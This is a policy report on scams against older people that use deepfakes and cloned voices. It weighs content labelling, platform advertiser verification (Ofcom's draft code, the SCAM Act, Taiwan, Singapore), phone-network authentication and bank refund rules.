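In September 2025 David Amron, a California surgeon who treats lipedema, a painful fat disorder, found a fake Facebook video in which he appeared to recommend a $50 "miracle" cream. Some of his patients bought the cream, and it took him months to get the video removed, according to AARP's *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*. Amron thinks criminals altered real videos of him that were already online.

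If criminals made the same video today with a commercial tool that follows the EU code, the tool would attach signed data and add a watermark. The criminals could remove the data, though probably not the watermark, by recording the video from a screen. They could also avoid both by using an open-weight model and switching off any watermarking. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but the Commission says it does not cover an open-source model supplied only as a component.

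If the video reached the EU, the criminals would have a legal duty to label it. The Commission gives a very similar example, in which a foreign company uses a celebrity deepfake in an advertisement shown in the EU. An individual scammer could not easily claim the exemption for personal use, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional. But a label would undermine the deception, and a person already committing fraud has little reason to fear a further fine for not labelling the video.

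If a fake video has no label, the viewer can't tell from this whether it is real, since genuine videos often have no label either. The missing label may even mislead her. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. AI labels may have a similar effect if people come to assume that platforms label every fake.

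Even if a label survived, it would not identify a scam, because honest companies also use AI in advertisements. An older person who sees "Made with AI" learns how the video was made, but not whether the cream works or the investment exists.

The platform can make better use of the same information by checking every advertisement for provenance data and watermarks before it runs. The shared detection method due in February 2027 should make this easier. If an advertisement combines an AI mark, a famous face and an investment offer, the platform can hold it for human review. This would catch only scammers who left a mark in place, but viewers would not have to do anything.

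Detection software also works better here than on ordinary phone calls, because fakes make up a larger share of what it examines. If 200 of 1,000 celebrity investment advertisements were fake, the detector from the earlier example would flag 190 of them and 16 of the genuine ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be correct. A wrong alarm would delay a genuine advertisement for review, a much smaller problem than telling a mother that her daughter's real voice is fake. Steve Beauchamp's loss began with a video of this kind, and a check before publication might have prevented the loss.

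### A cloned voice on the phone

A live call offers fewer chances to intervene. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice with a commercial product may produce audio with both signed data and a watermark, but a phone call transmits the sound, not the file, so the signed data never reaches the mother's phone. The watermark may arrive damaged. Her phone would then need software that could detect that company's watermark during the call, and she would have to notice the warning while someone was crying and asking for bail money.

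The EU's rules do not provide for this. They require detectors for people who want to check a particular piece of content, and the Commission interprets the deadline for informing those people as the moment they decide to check and open the detector. A parent on a call about a supposed emergency is unlikely to do that, and usually has no recording to upload. The Commission does exempt live, unrecorded content from marking, but only if marking is not technically feasible and the audience knows that AI is involved. A scam call would not qualify because the victim does not know this, but enforcing the rule would not help the person who had answered the call. Phone networks can authenticate the number a call comes from, but this does not authenticate the voice.

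The rules also don't cover most of the text in a romance scam. California's marking duty covers images, video and audio, but not text. The EU's covers text, but the code requires no watermark in passages under 200 tokens (about 150 English words), according to Freshfields, and most chat messages are shorter than that. The Commission also exempts translation and light polishing, and scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT for both. Article 50 separately requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, but this does not apply when a worker pastes the model's reply into the chat.

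### Proving that a message is genuine

Provenance can help older people more when honest organisations use it to identify themselves. In Microsoft's analysis of 2025 reports to AARP's fraud helpline, impostors posed as a business or government agency in about 20,400 scams and as a relative in 700. These figures count reports, not losses, but they suggest that many older victims would benefit from a reliable way to tell whether a message really comes from their bank.

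A bank could sign its videos, send important messages only through its own app, and use the app to confirm calls. Monzo, a British bank, introduced call confirmation in 2023. A customer who receives a call can open the app to see whether Monzo staff are on the line. This does not use C2PA, and it works whether the caller's voice is real or synthetic. If the app does not confirm the call, the customer has reason to suspect that the caller is not from the bank, because the bank controls every genuine call and can confirm each one.

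The check still works only if the customer makes it. A scammer may say that hackers have taken over the app, and some older customers do not bank by phone or computer at all. The check also cannot help when a scammer invents an investment firm or a lover, because there is no real sender who could confirm the message.

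## Duties on online platforms

Scammers who invent an investment firm can easily find investors by buying advertisements on a social network. The platform decides who sees each advertisement and earns money from showing it. Consumer groups and banks therefore want the law to require platforms to check advertisers before showing their advertisements and to remove scams quickly, with heavy penalties for platforms that fail to do so.

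In the United Kingdom, 66% of bank transfer fraud in 2025 started online, according to UK Finance figures in Which?'s *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines*. UK Finance represents banks, which have an interest in moving responsibility to platforms. It also counts email and dating apps as online, so paid advertisements account for only some of the 66%. *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, cites a 2023 survey in which 20% of fraud victims said scammers had reached them through an advertisement. Among online methods, only direct messages were more common.

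Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money to fraudulent advertisements each year, and that their losses total over £200 million, or roughly £1,000 each. That average includes both people who paid for a coat that never arrived and people who lost their savings. Investment scams cause the largest losses. They made up 38% of losses to authorised payment fraud in the first half of 2025, and 96% of these scams start online.

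Some scam advertisements reach mainly older people. The Alliance for Retired Americans' *Social Media Platform Meta Made Millions from Fraudulent Medicare Ads* (2026) summarises research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Advertisements from 30 of the most active scam accounts received an estimated 215 million views in a year, nearly three-quarters of them from people aged 65 and over. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $14.3 million from these advertisements, according to All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads That Hit Seniors*. That is about seven cents a view, so a scammer who takes $5,000 from one person can pay for about 75,000 views.

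Meta replied that it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. But the 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it leaves out any that Meta missed.

### What Meta's documents show

Ofcom argues that platforms have weak incentives to act against fraud, because users bear the losses and fewer fraudulent advertisements mean less revenue for platforms. Internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters support this argument. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the Reuters articles, which began to appear in November 2025.

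In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of its revenue for the year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos. By a narrower estimate, Meta showed users about 15 billion advertisements with clear signs of fraud each day and earned about $7 billion a year from them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure.

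The documents also describe how Meta treats advertisers it suspects of fraud. Before each auction for advertising space, Meta's software estimates the probability that a bidder is committing fraud. Meta bans the bidder only if that probability is at least 95%. Suspects who score lower can keep advertising, but they have to pay more to win. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue after Meta introduced these higher prices, so they probably did some good. However, they are likely to work least well against scams that take the most from each victim, since those scammers can best afford to pay. People who click on one scam advertisement are also likely to see more, because Meta's system selects advertisements based on what seems to interest them.

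Meta has had better results when it put more effort into enforcement. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. The percentages are Meta's own, but they come from internal documents, which the company had less reason to slant in its favor.

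Many governments want Meta to adopt advertiser verification, which means checking an advertiser's identity, and any licence it needs, before its advertisements run. According to a later Reuters article, which Carrier Management (2025) republished, Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, or 1.2% of its 2024 revenue. Blocking those who remained unverified could cost up to another 4.8%, or $7.9 billion. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, although its staff thought they could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks.

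Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue already comes from advertisers it considers verified. He also denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation. Another internal analysis estimated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. This suggests that a large enough penalty would make verification the cheaper choice.

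### Ofcom's draft code

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms to prevent people from encountering fraudulent paid advertisements and to swiftly remove any they learn of. In July 2026 Ofcom published a draft code that sets out how. The draft applies to social networks and search engines with at least 7 million monthly UK users.

Under the draft code, when someone opens an account to advertise a savings bond from a well-known bank, the platform should check that they work for the bank or on its behalf. It should also check whether they are a banned advertiser trying to return, and look for warning signs, such as a link that takes moderators to a harmless page and everyone else to a scam. Because the bond is a financial product, the platform should also confirm, before showing the advertisement to anyone in the UK, that the advertiser has legal permission to offer it.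 Normally, the advertiser must be authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or have approval from a firm that is.

If the advertisement still turns out to be fraudulent, the platform should ban the account holder and take reasonable steps to stop them from returning. The code would also have platforms protect accounts against hijacking, since a scammer who takes over an honest business's account inherits its good record.

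Platforms increasingly offer advertisers AI tools that generate text, pictures, audio and video. Ofcom wants platforms to test whether scammers could use these tools to make fraudulent advertisements, and to deal with any weaknesses they find. This would not stop a scammer from uploading a deepfake made with another company's tool.

Ofcom also wants every platform to have an advertisement library that anyone can search. It would contain each advertisement while it ran and for a year afterwards, along with the advertiser's name, the account's previous names and the intended audience. Expert organisations could report suspected scams through a dedicated channel.

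Meta already has such a library, but Reuters found that it had managed what regulators saw there. Staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. This removed real scams but also made the remaining problem look smaller than it was. Stone said that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading. Ofcom's proposal would make this tactic less effective if, as its wording suggests, deleted advertisements had to stay in the library for a year.

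Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ten percent of Meta's total 2024 revenue was about $16 billion, roughly what the company had expected to earn from scams and banned goods that year. Which? reports that Meta has gone to court to reduce the possible fines.

The code is not yet in force, so it has no results to measure. The consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027. Ofcom also intends to propose that platforms use software to find fraudulent advertisements automatically. On 1 December 2026 the UK government backed the draft measures. Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, said they would help prevent social media from becoming a "scammer's paradise", according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*. Parliament passed the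 Act in 2023, and Which? has repeatedly criticised the delay, though it supports the proposals.

The draft code does not cover unpaid posts, such as fake profiles, free listings or influencers' recommendations. Ofcom's earlier codes on illegal content apply to those. The draft code also does not cover news websites, where Which? found a deepfake of Richard Branson promoting a bogus diabetes cure. Manning (2026) points out in *Why are The Times and Sky News reporting on scam ads* that news publishers still run many of the fake advertisements their journalists warn about.

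### The SCAM Act

The U.S. Senate's *SCAM Act* (2026) would require platforms to check the identity of everyone who buys an advertisement. Individuals would have to provide government-issued identification, and businesses would have to prove that they legally exist. Platforms would also have to take reasonable measures to catch false, stolen and synthetic identities.

After receiving a report, a platform would have 72 hours to investigate and, if it found fraud, another 24 hours to remove the advertisement. A scam could therefore stay online for up to four days after someone reported it.

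The bill's main prohibition would bar a platform from accepting payment for a fraudulent advertisement without having taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The law would presume that the platform's steps were reasonable if it could show that it had followed an anti-fraud programme approved by the FTC.

Victims could sue for their losses, and a court could triple the award if the platform had acted knowingly or wilfully. Section 230's main protection would not shield platforms from these claims. If the fake Elon Musk video that Steve Beauchamp saw was a paid advertisement, a law like this could have given him a claim against a company that can afford to pay. He would still have had to prove that the platform's precautions were inadequate.

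Victims who sue platforms currently have to overcome Section 230. All About Cookies reports that a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Section 230 partly protected Meta, but that the court allowed a related case to proceed on the theory that Meta had broken its own terms of service.

The SCAM Act would cover services that mainly provide a forum for users' own content, which includes Facebook but apparently not search engines. Its supporters include AARP and the American Bankers Association, according to LexisNexis. It was still a bill on 13 March 2026, when *Welch Joins Bipartisan Bill to Crack Down on Online Scams* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2026) announced another cosponsor.

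### Results in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan already requires large platforms to verify all their advertisers. Its first law, in 2023, covered only financial advertising, and regulators thought Meta's response was inadequate. They imposed stricter rules in 2024 and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

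Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam advertisements by 96% and impersonation scams by 94% over the past year. Meta's tests found that verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by at most 29% in the markets that required it. The ministry's figures cover two types of scam over a longer period, during which Taiwan also used its own AI system to scan Meta's advertisements and set up a public reporting portal. Meta's tests are probably a better guide to what verification achieves by itself. Neither set of figures measures how much money people lost.

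Some of the harm avoided in Taiwan moved to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often elsewhere. An internal document noted that the revenue moved to other countries and added, "This would go for harm as well." Figures from Taiwan alone therefore overstate the worldwide benefit. Older Americans may have seen some of the advertisements blocked in Taiwan.

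The fines Taiwan has imposed on Meta are small, about $590,000 in 2025. Meta calculated that, before the stricter rules, $342 million of its annual advertising business in Taiwan broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. The threat of much larger fines seems to have had more effect than the fines imposed.

Singapore has concentrated on impersonation. In September 2025 its police ordered Meta to strengthen facial recognition on Facebook to find scams impersonating senior government office holders, and to prioritise reports from users in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) reports that police disrupted about 2,000 such scam advertisements and accounts in the year to June.

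Facial recognition software converts a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for genuine photographs. This method is suited to finding deepfakes of public figures. A deepfake of a minister has to look like the minister to deceive anybody, so making it more realistic would not help the scammer avoid a match.

The police then saw fewer scams impersonating the listed officials, but they published no figures, and scammers switched to impersonating people the order did not cover. In January 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs announced a second order, which extended protection to other officials, people at high risk of impersonation and notable Facebook users (*Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act*, 2026). Meta faces a fine of up to S$1 million if it fails to comply, and up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues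 after conviction.

The high-risk group includes people whose impersonation has already been reported to the police. A doctor in David Amron's position could therefore get protection in Singapore, but only after the first fake appeared. The software can't help when a scammer invents a financial adviser, because there are no genuine photographs to match against.

### The burden on honest advertisers

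Verification takes time and may cost honest businesses money. A company that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta it would charge at least $20 per advertiser. A café that spends $50 on advertising its reopening would notice that charge if Meta passed it on. But a business would not need a new identity check for every advertisement. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, so most businesses can evidently manage the process, although the figure may leave out those that gave up.

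Stricter enforcement will also stop some honest businesses from advertising. Suppose Meta's software gives each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% probability of being a fraudster. If the software is accurate, 800 are fraudsters and 200 are honest. Meta's 95% rule lets all of them keep advertising. Banning them all would stop the 800 fraudsters but also exclude the 200 honest businesses, some of which may depend on Facebook for customers. Meta could instead pause all 1,000 accounts and ask for documents. Most of the honest businesses could presumably provide them, while many of the fraudsters would have to find a false identity or give up.

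Under Ofcom's draft code, advertisers have a right to appeal and platforms should decide appeals promptly. The SCAM Act provides no appeal for advertisers. It also preserves the part of Section 230 that protects platforms when they remove material in good faith. A platform could therefore be sued for leaving up a scam but would face little legal risk for removing an honest advertisement, so it might remove too many honest advertisements.

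### Stolen identities

Since 2018 Meta has required anyone placing political advertisements in the United States to provide a valid identity document and a confirmed US address. Even so, Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 63 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political advertisements on Meta's platforms. Some used deepfakes of Donald Trump and Elon Musk to promote nonexistent government payments. Many of the advertisements targeted "seniors" with false offers of Medicare or Social Security benefits. Meta disabled some of the accounts, often after they had spent substantial sums, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025).

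These advertisers spent nearly $780,000 each on average, so the price of a purchased ID would hardly deter them. Criminals also use generative AI to forge identity documents and get past checks at financial institutions, and Ofcom warns that they could use the same technique in advertising fraud.

Supporters of verification can reply that imperfect checks still help. In Taiwan, Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. Honest businesses are more willing to submit their details, so this does not prove that verification halves the problem. But scammers find it harder to evade bans when they need a new identity for each account.

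A licence check is harder to pass than an identity check. A stolen passport may convince a platform that the advertiser is a real person, but it does not show that the person is authorised to sell investments. The scammer would have to pose as an authorised firm, and Ofcom also proposes in its draft code that platforms check that the account holder works for the firm. These two checks are probably the most useful part of the draft code for older people, given how much they lose to investment scams. The checks would not stop advertisements for fake Medicare benefits or miracle creams. They also depend on the platform recognising that an advertisement is selling an investment, which is difficult if it only invites people to join a free discussion group.

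### Unpaid posts and private messages

Scammers often use an advertisement only to start a conversation on another platform. In one Taiwanese case, according to Kocpc, an advertising company placed many advertisements that impersonated investment experts and drew people into chat groups outside Meta's platforms. Meta cannot see the messages or requests for money in those groups.

Scammers can also reach people without advertisements. In the documents reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta estimated that its users encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, on top of the 15 billion scam advertisements. The unpaid attempts included fake dating profiles and free listings on Facebook Marketplace. Neither Ofcom's draft advertising code nor the SCAM Act would apply to them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about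 fraudsters who sent messages.

Losing access to advertising would still make many scams more expensive to run. People who respond to an advertisement have already shown some interest, whereas a scammer who sends unsolicited messages has to contact many people who will never reply, even if a language model writes the messages. But stricter advertising rules would make little difference to a romance scammer who finds victims through a fake dating profile.

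## Duties on phone and messaging networks

Scammers who find victims without advertising still have to contact them, often by phone or text, and a call using a cloned voice does no harm unless someone answers it. Phone companies can block the call or hide a false number, regardless of which AI product generated the voice. Regulators in the United States and Britain want them to do more of both.

Calls suit scammers because they reach nearly everyone and let the caller pressure one person at a time, as Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026) explains. In a February 2026 survey, 39% of UK landline users had received a suspicious call on their landline in the past three months, and 32% of mobile users had on their mobile.

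Some scams combine texts and calls. *Made in China, Paid by Seniors*, Stokes's (2026) testimony for AARP, describes one that begins with a text, apparently from the target's bank, asking whether a payment is genuine. When the target replies "No", the phone rings immediately. The caller claims to be a fraud investigator and helps the target move the money somewhere "safe". One victim, Magis, lost more than $1 million to scammers posing as her bank's investigators. A phone company might have stopped the text or the call. Nothing in Stokes's account suggests that the scammers used AI, so safeguards in AI products might have made no difference.

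Checks on incoming calls can't protect people who call the scammer. Helen, a Californian in the same testimony, dialled a number from a fake virus warning on her computer and lost most of her retirement savings. Ofcom's phone rules also don't cover calls over WhatsApp and similar apps.

### How callers fake a number

In Britain, each call carries two numbers. The Presentation Number appears on the recipient's screen, while phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call came from. Callers can change the Presentation Number for good reasons. For example, a call centre working for a bank may display the bank's main number so that customers know whom to call back. Scammers use the same feature to display a number that isn't theirs, which is called spoofing.

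Spoofing a phone number can make a voice clone much more convincing. If a scammer calls a woman and displays her daughter's number, her phone will probably show the daughter's name, and the cloned voice will then seem to confirm that the daughter is calling.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, requires phone companies to authenticate calls using the STIR/SHAKEN standards. Congress called for the system in 2019, and companies have been introducing it for about five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026).

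The system uses the same kind of digital signature as provenance data. The phone company that puts a call on the network signs a short record of the caller's number and how much the company knows about the caller. The record travels with the call through any companies in between, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. It can use the result to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as suspicious or block it.

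The signing company chooses one of three levels, which the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) defines. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows how often calls at each level turned out to be robocalls (automated calls):

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 1.6% |
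| B | It knows its customer but has not verified the link to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 7.8% |

TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from the phone companies that use it. In these figures, robocalls were about five times as common at level C as at level A, so a call's level seems to give some indication of whether it is a robocall.

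Even a correct A-level signature proves only that the caller is authorized to use the number. It does not show who is speaking, whether the voice is synthetic, or whether the caller is honest. A scammer who rents a number and passes the phone company's checks can correctly receive an A. The mother still needs another way to check that she is talking to her daughter, such as a family code word.

A low level doesn't prove that a call is fraudulent either. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls might get a C and that phone companies might then block them or mark them as spam.

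### When the signature is wrong

Phone companies also give A-level signatures to calls that don't qualify for them. Lingo Telecom gave one to each of 3,978 robocalls that carried the fake Biden message in January 2024. The caller had spoofed the number, but Lingo accepted its customer's assurance that the customer had the right to use the numbers.

Phone companies have made the same mistake with other calls. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B rating. Numeracle, which has argued that phone companies can't be trusted to vet callers, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. Both organisations were arguing for stricter rules, but the Lingo case shows that illegal calls can get high ratings.

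Many calls arrive unsigned. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet protocol, so a call can lose its signature when it passes through older equipment. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls in TransNexus's data arrived signed, the highest share it had recorded. Scammers can look for the companies with the weakest checks, and signing rates differ widely by company size. In 2025, 85% of traffic between the largest US phone companies was signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, according to TNS (2026), another call-authentication vendor.

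The FCC thinks unclear rules cause many of the wrong signatures, but it also blames companies that knowingly or carelessly carry illegal calls. Phone companies earn money from traffic, so they lose revenue when they turn away a suspicious customer. There may not be many offenders. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, attributed 80% of the problem calls it studied to 25 phone companies.

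In May 2026 the FCC proposed that every phone company verify the identity of the companies it accepts calls from, monitor their traffic and act on signs of abuse. It also proposed stricter conditions for giving a call an A, the highest level of caller ID attestation. The company that serves the caller directly would have to choose the level, even if it resells another company's service. At present the company that signs a reseller's calls may know nothing about the person making them.

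Two months later, the FCC (2026) proposed tightening its registration database. US phone companies may accept calls only from companies listed there, so removal is a severe penalty that cuts a company off from the network. However, its owners may register again under another name, which the FCC is also trying to prevent.

These are all proposals, so they have no results yet. The existing system is hard to judge by the total number of robocalls, because that total includes appointment reminders and other lawful messages and could rise even if fraud fell. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) counted 44.5 billion robocalls in the first ten months of 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, although the monthly number had fallen since April.

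### The ruling on AI voices

In February 2024, shortly after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls using an artificial or prerecorded voice. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law-firm note, points out that the FCC's press release (2024) went too far in announcing that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal, because callers can still use them if they meet the Act's conditions. A telemarketer, for example, generally needs the recipient's written consent first.

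The ruling also applies when a live person controls the synthetic voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A scammer who talks to a mother through a clone of her daughter's voice therefore can't escape the Act by arguing that a human made the call.

The ruling changes little for that mother, however. Demanding bail money under a false identity was already a crime, and the ruling does not help her phone company recognise a synthetic voice. It gives state attorneys general another basis for legal action, which is probably most useful against telemarketers and political consultants, because they have offices and assets and the authorities can usually find them.

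The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed defining AI-generated calls and requiring callers to tell recipients about them. Honest businesses would presumably comply, but scammers have no more reason to disclose a cloned voice than to label a deepfake. The FCC's 2026 proposals may do more to prevent fraud because they would require phone companies to act, and those companies need the FCC's permission to carry calls.

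### Foreign calls with domestic numbers

Phone companies can stop some spoofed calls without judging the caller, because a call from abroad that displays a domestic landline number is probably spoofed. Under its guidance, Ofcom has expected UK phone companies to block most such calls since January 2025. BT introduced the measure early and stopped up to one million calls a day in the first month, according to Ofcom's *Clamping down on scam calls from abroad*.

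Calls from abroad that display a UK mobile number are harder to screen because the caller may be a scammer or a customer on holiday. Phone companies have no common method of checking every such call, so Ofcom left these calls out of its blocking guidance.

From 15 July 2027, Ofcom will expect phone companies to connect calls from abroad that show a UK mobile number but withhold the number, unless the call arrives by a route that verifies it. Ofcom also considered having mobile companies route their customers' calls home from abroad through the UK for checking, but dropped the idea because it would have raised costs without improving protection.

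Ofcom's own survey suggests that withholding numbers will have a modest effect on whether people answer. In February 2026, 24% of phone users said they were likely to answer an unrecognised UK mobile number, compared with 17% for a withheld number and 8% for an unrecognised foreign one. If people behave as they say, withholding the number on calls that would otherwise show an unrecognised UK mobile number would reduce the share they answer by less than a third. Showing that the call came from abroad might reduce it much more.

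The benefit could be larger in family emergency scams. A scammer abroad will no longer be able to spoof a daughter's UK mobile number so that her name appears on her mother's phone. But some genuine calls from travellers will also show no number, so a withheld number will not prove that the caller is an impostor.

In the United States, the FCC has proposed that phone companies label calls from abroad and that foreign callers not be able to display US numbers, according to *FCC Proposes Tougher Standards for Call Labeling and Foreign-Originated Calls*. In *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), the FCC also asks whether financial bonds could deter illegal calls from abroad.

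In February 2025, 42% of UK phone users reported a suspicious call (Ofcom, 2025). A year later, 37% did. The landline block may have contributed to the fall, but so may many other things. The survey also misses people who never suspected the caller, who are the most likely to have lost money.

Scammers can avoid spoofing blocks by using real domestic numbers. Some operate SIM farms, which hold many SIM cards and can make calls or send texts in bulk. The UK government has banned SIM farms, but a criminal who needs only a few numbers can buy ordinary SIM cards.

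### Registries for text messages

Text messages have a similar weakness. Businesses can send texts that display a name instead of a number, and many phones group texts by the sender's name. A scammer who copies a bank's name can therefore make a false warning appear below the bank's real messages.

A sender registry reserves each name for the organisation that owns it. Singapore opened one in March 2022 and in January 2023 made registration compulsory for organisations that use sender names. Recipients see "Likely-SCAM" in place of an unregistered name.

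Singapore's telecom regulator reported 64% fewer text-message scams in the second quarter of 2022 than in the last quarter of 2021. The registry probably contributed to this drop, but the comparison overstates its effect because the starting figure was unusually high. In December 2021, scammers sent a wave of texts impersonating the bank OCBC, and about 790 customers lost S$13.7 million. Registration was also still voluntary in 2022. Total reported scam losses did not fall for long and reached S$1.1 billion in 2024, which suggests that scammers had many other ways to reach people.

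Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) gives UK mobile companies and the firms that send texts for businesses more responsibility for stopping scam texts. They must check that a sender's name fits its business. A hairdresser, for instance, should not be sending messages about parcel deliveries. Mobile companies must also block known scam links and numbers and limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM card can send. They already block an estimated 600 million scam texts a year, yet in a February 2026 survey, 40% of UK mobile users reported receiving a suspicious message in the previous three months.

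Checks on names and links would miss the "wrong number" texts that start many investment scams. Stokes gives the example of a stranger's text asking "Bob" whether dinner is still on for seven, which contains no company name or link. Volume limits may restrict how many people receive such texts, but once somebody replies, the scammer can move the conversation to an app that these rules don't cover.

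Singapore already makes telecom firms liable for some scam losses, and Australia plans to make them share liability (HSF Kramer, 2026).

### Warnings during a call

A scammer with a valid number can pass every network check, but the request for money may still reveal the scam. In November 2024 Google began testing software on Pixel phones in the United States that uses an AI model on the phone to detect such requests during calls. If a caller claiming to be from the user's bank urges them to move money to keep it safe, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning.

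Unlike deepfake detection, scam-detection software looks for the pattern of a scam, so it can respond the same way to a cloned voice and a human impostor. It can also warn the victim during the call, before they send any money.

Google left the feature off by default, so it protected only people who knew about it and turned it on. It also did not analyse calls from saved contacts. This keeps family conversations private, but if a scammer spoofs a relative's saved number, the phone may treat the call as coming from that relative and not analyse it. The feature does not protect older people when they use a landline.

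Google did not publish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it introduced its scam-call warning feature. Without both, outsiders can't judge how many scams it catches or how often it interrupts a genuine call from a bank. Even a good detection rate would not show how many people hang up after a warning, because a frightened person may believe a caller who says to ignore it.

Many people will object to software that listens to their calls. Google responds that the analysis happens on the phone itself, which neither stores the audio nor sends it to Google. This greatly reduces the risk that hackers or Google's staff will hear private conversations.

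Detecting scams on the phone itself does not fully address an objection from Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. When Google demonstrated the idea in May 2024, she warned that software able to recognise scams could later recognise other things, such as people seeking reproductive care. Processing on the device does not limit what a company or government might make the phone look for. Users have some protection if the feature stays optional and reports nothing to anyone else, but if it is optional, the people most at risk may never switch it on.

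### Call blockers in the home

Landline users can install a call blocker, a device that connects to the phone line. On its strictest setting, it lets through only calls from numbers that the user or a relative has approved. This setting can suit a person with dementia, who may not understand a warning or remember it by the next call.

Trading standards services, which enforce consumer law in Britain, have fitted call blockers in the homes of older people and people with dementia and reported that the devices stop nearly all nuisance calls. This is encouraging, but the figures include unwanted sales calls as well as scam calls and do not measure how much money the devices saved.

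A strict list of approved numbers blocks a hospital calling from an unfamiliar number. A person who can still manage their own calls may also resent a relative deciding who can reach them. The call-blocking device relies on the number the network supplies, so a scammer who spoofs an approved number will get through.

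## Refunds by banks and shared liability

If a scammer gets past the platform and the phone network, a bank may still be able to stop the payment. Governments disagree about how much of the loss the bank should bear if it doesn't. Since October 2024, British payment providers have had to refund eligible victims of authorised payment fraud under a policy called mandatory reimbursement. The policy applies whether or not the scammer used AI, so victims do not have to prove that a voice was cloned.

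### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Supporters of refunds rely on an argument that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied to accidents. He argued that the law should place a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent it. An older customer may get only one convincing scam call in her life and has to recognise it while she is frightened, whereas her bank handles millions of payments and can compare hers with thousands of known scams.

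The bank's share of the loss affects what it will do. Suppose a bank identifies 1,000 risky payments of £500 each, of which 4% are fraudulent. Without any checks, 40 customers will lose £20,000 between them. A check costs £6 per payment, or £6,000 in total, and stops half the fraud, so it saves £10,000. Whether the bank runs it depends on how much of that saving the bank receives:

| Bank's share of losses | Refunds the check saves the bank | Cost of the check | Bank's gain or loss |
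|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £6,000 | −£6,000 |
| Half | £5,000 | £6,000 | −£1,000 |
| All | £10,000 | £6,000 | +£4,000 |

A bank that bears half the loss will not run the check, even though the check saves £4,000 more than it costs.

Splitting the loss still makes sense because a second bank holds the scammer's account. That bank can check who opens accounts and notice when one receives money from strangers and is emptied within minutes. If the sending bank refunded the whole loss, the receiving bank would have little financial reason to do either. Suppose the receiving bank could stop £8,000 of fraud by spending £3,000 on closing suspicious accounts. If it had to bear half the loss, preventing that fraud would save it £4,000, so it would act.

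An equal split therefore encourages both banks to take cheap precautions but discourages some more expensive ones that would still be worthwhile. The receiving bank could in principle help pay for the £6 check, since it would also save £5,000, but hundreds of firms would have to negotiate such deals with one another.

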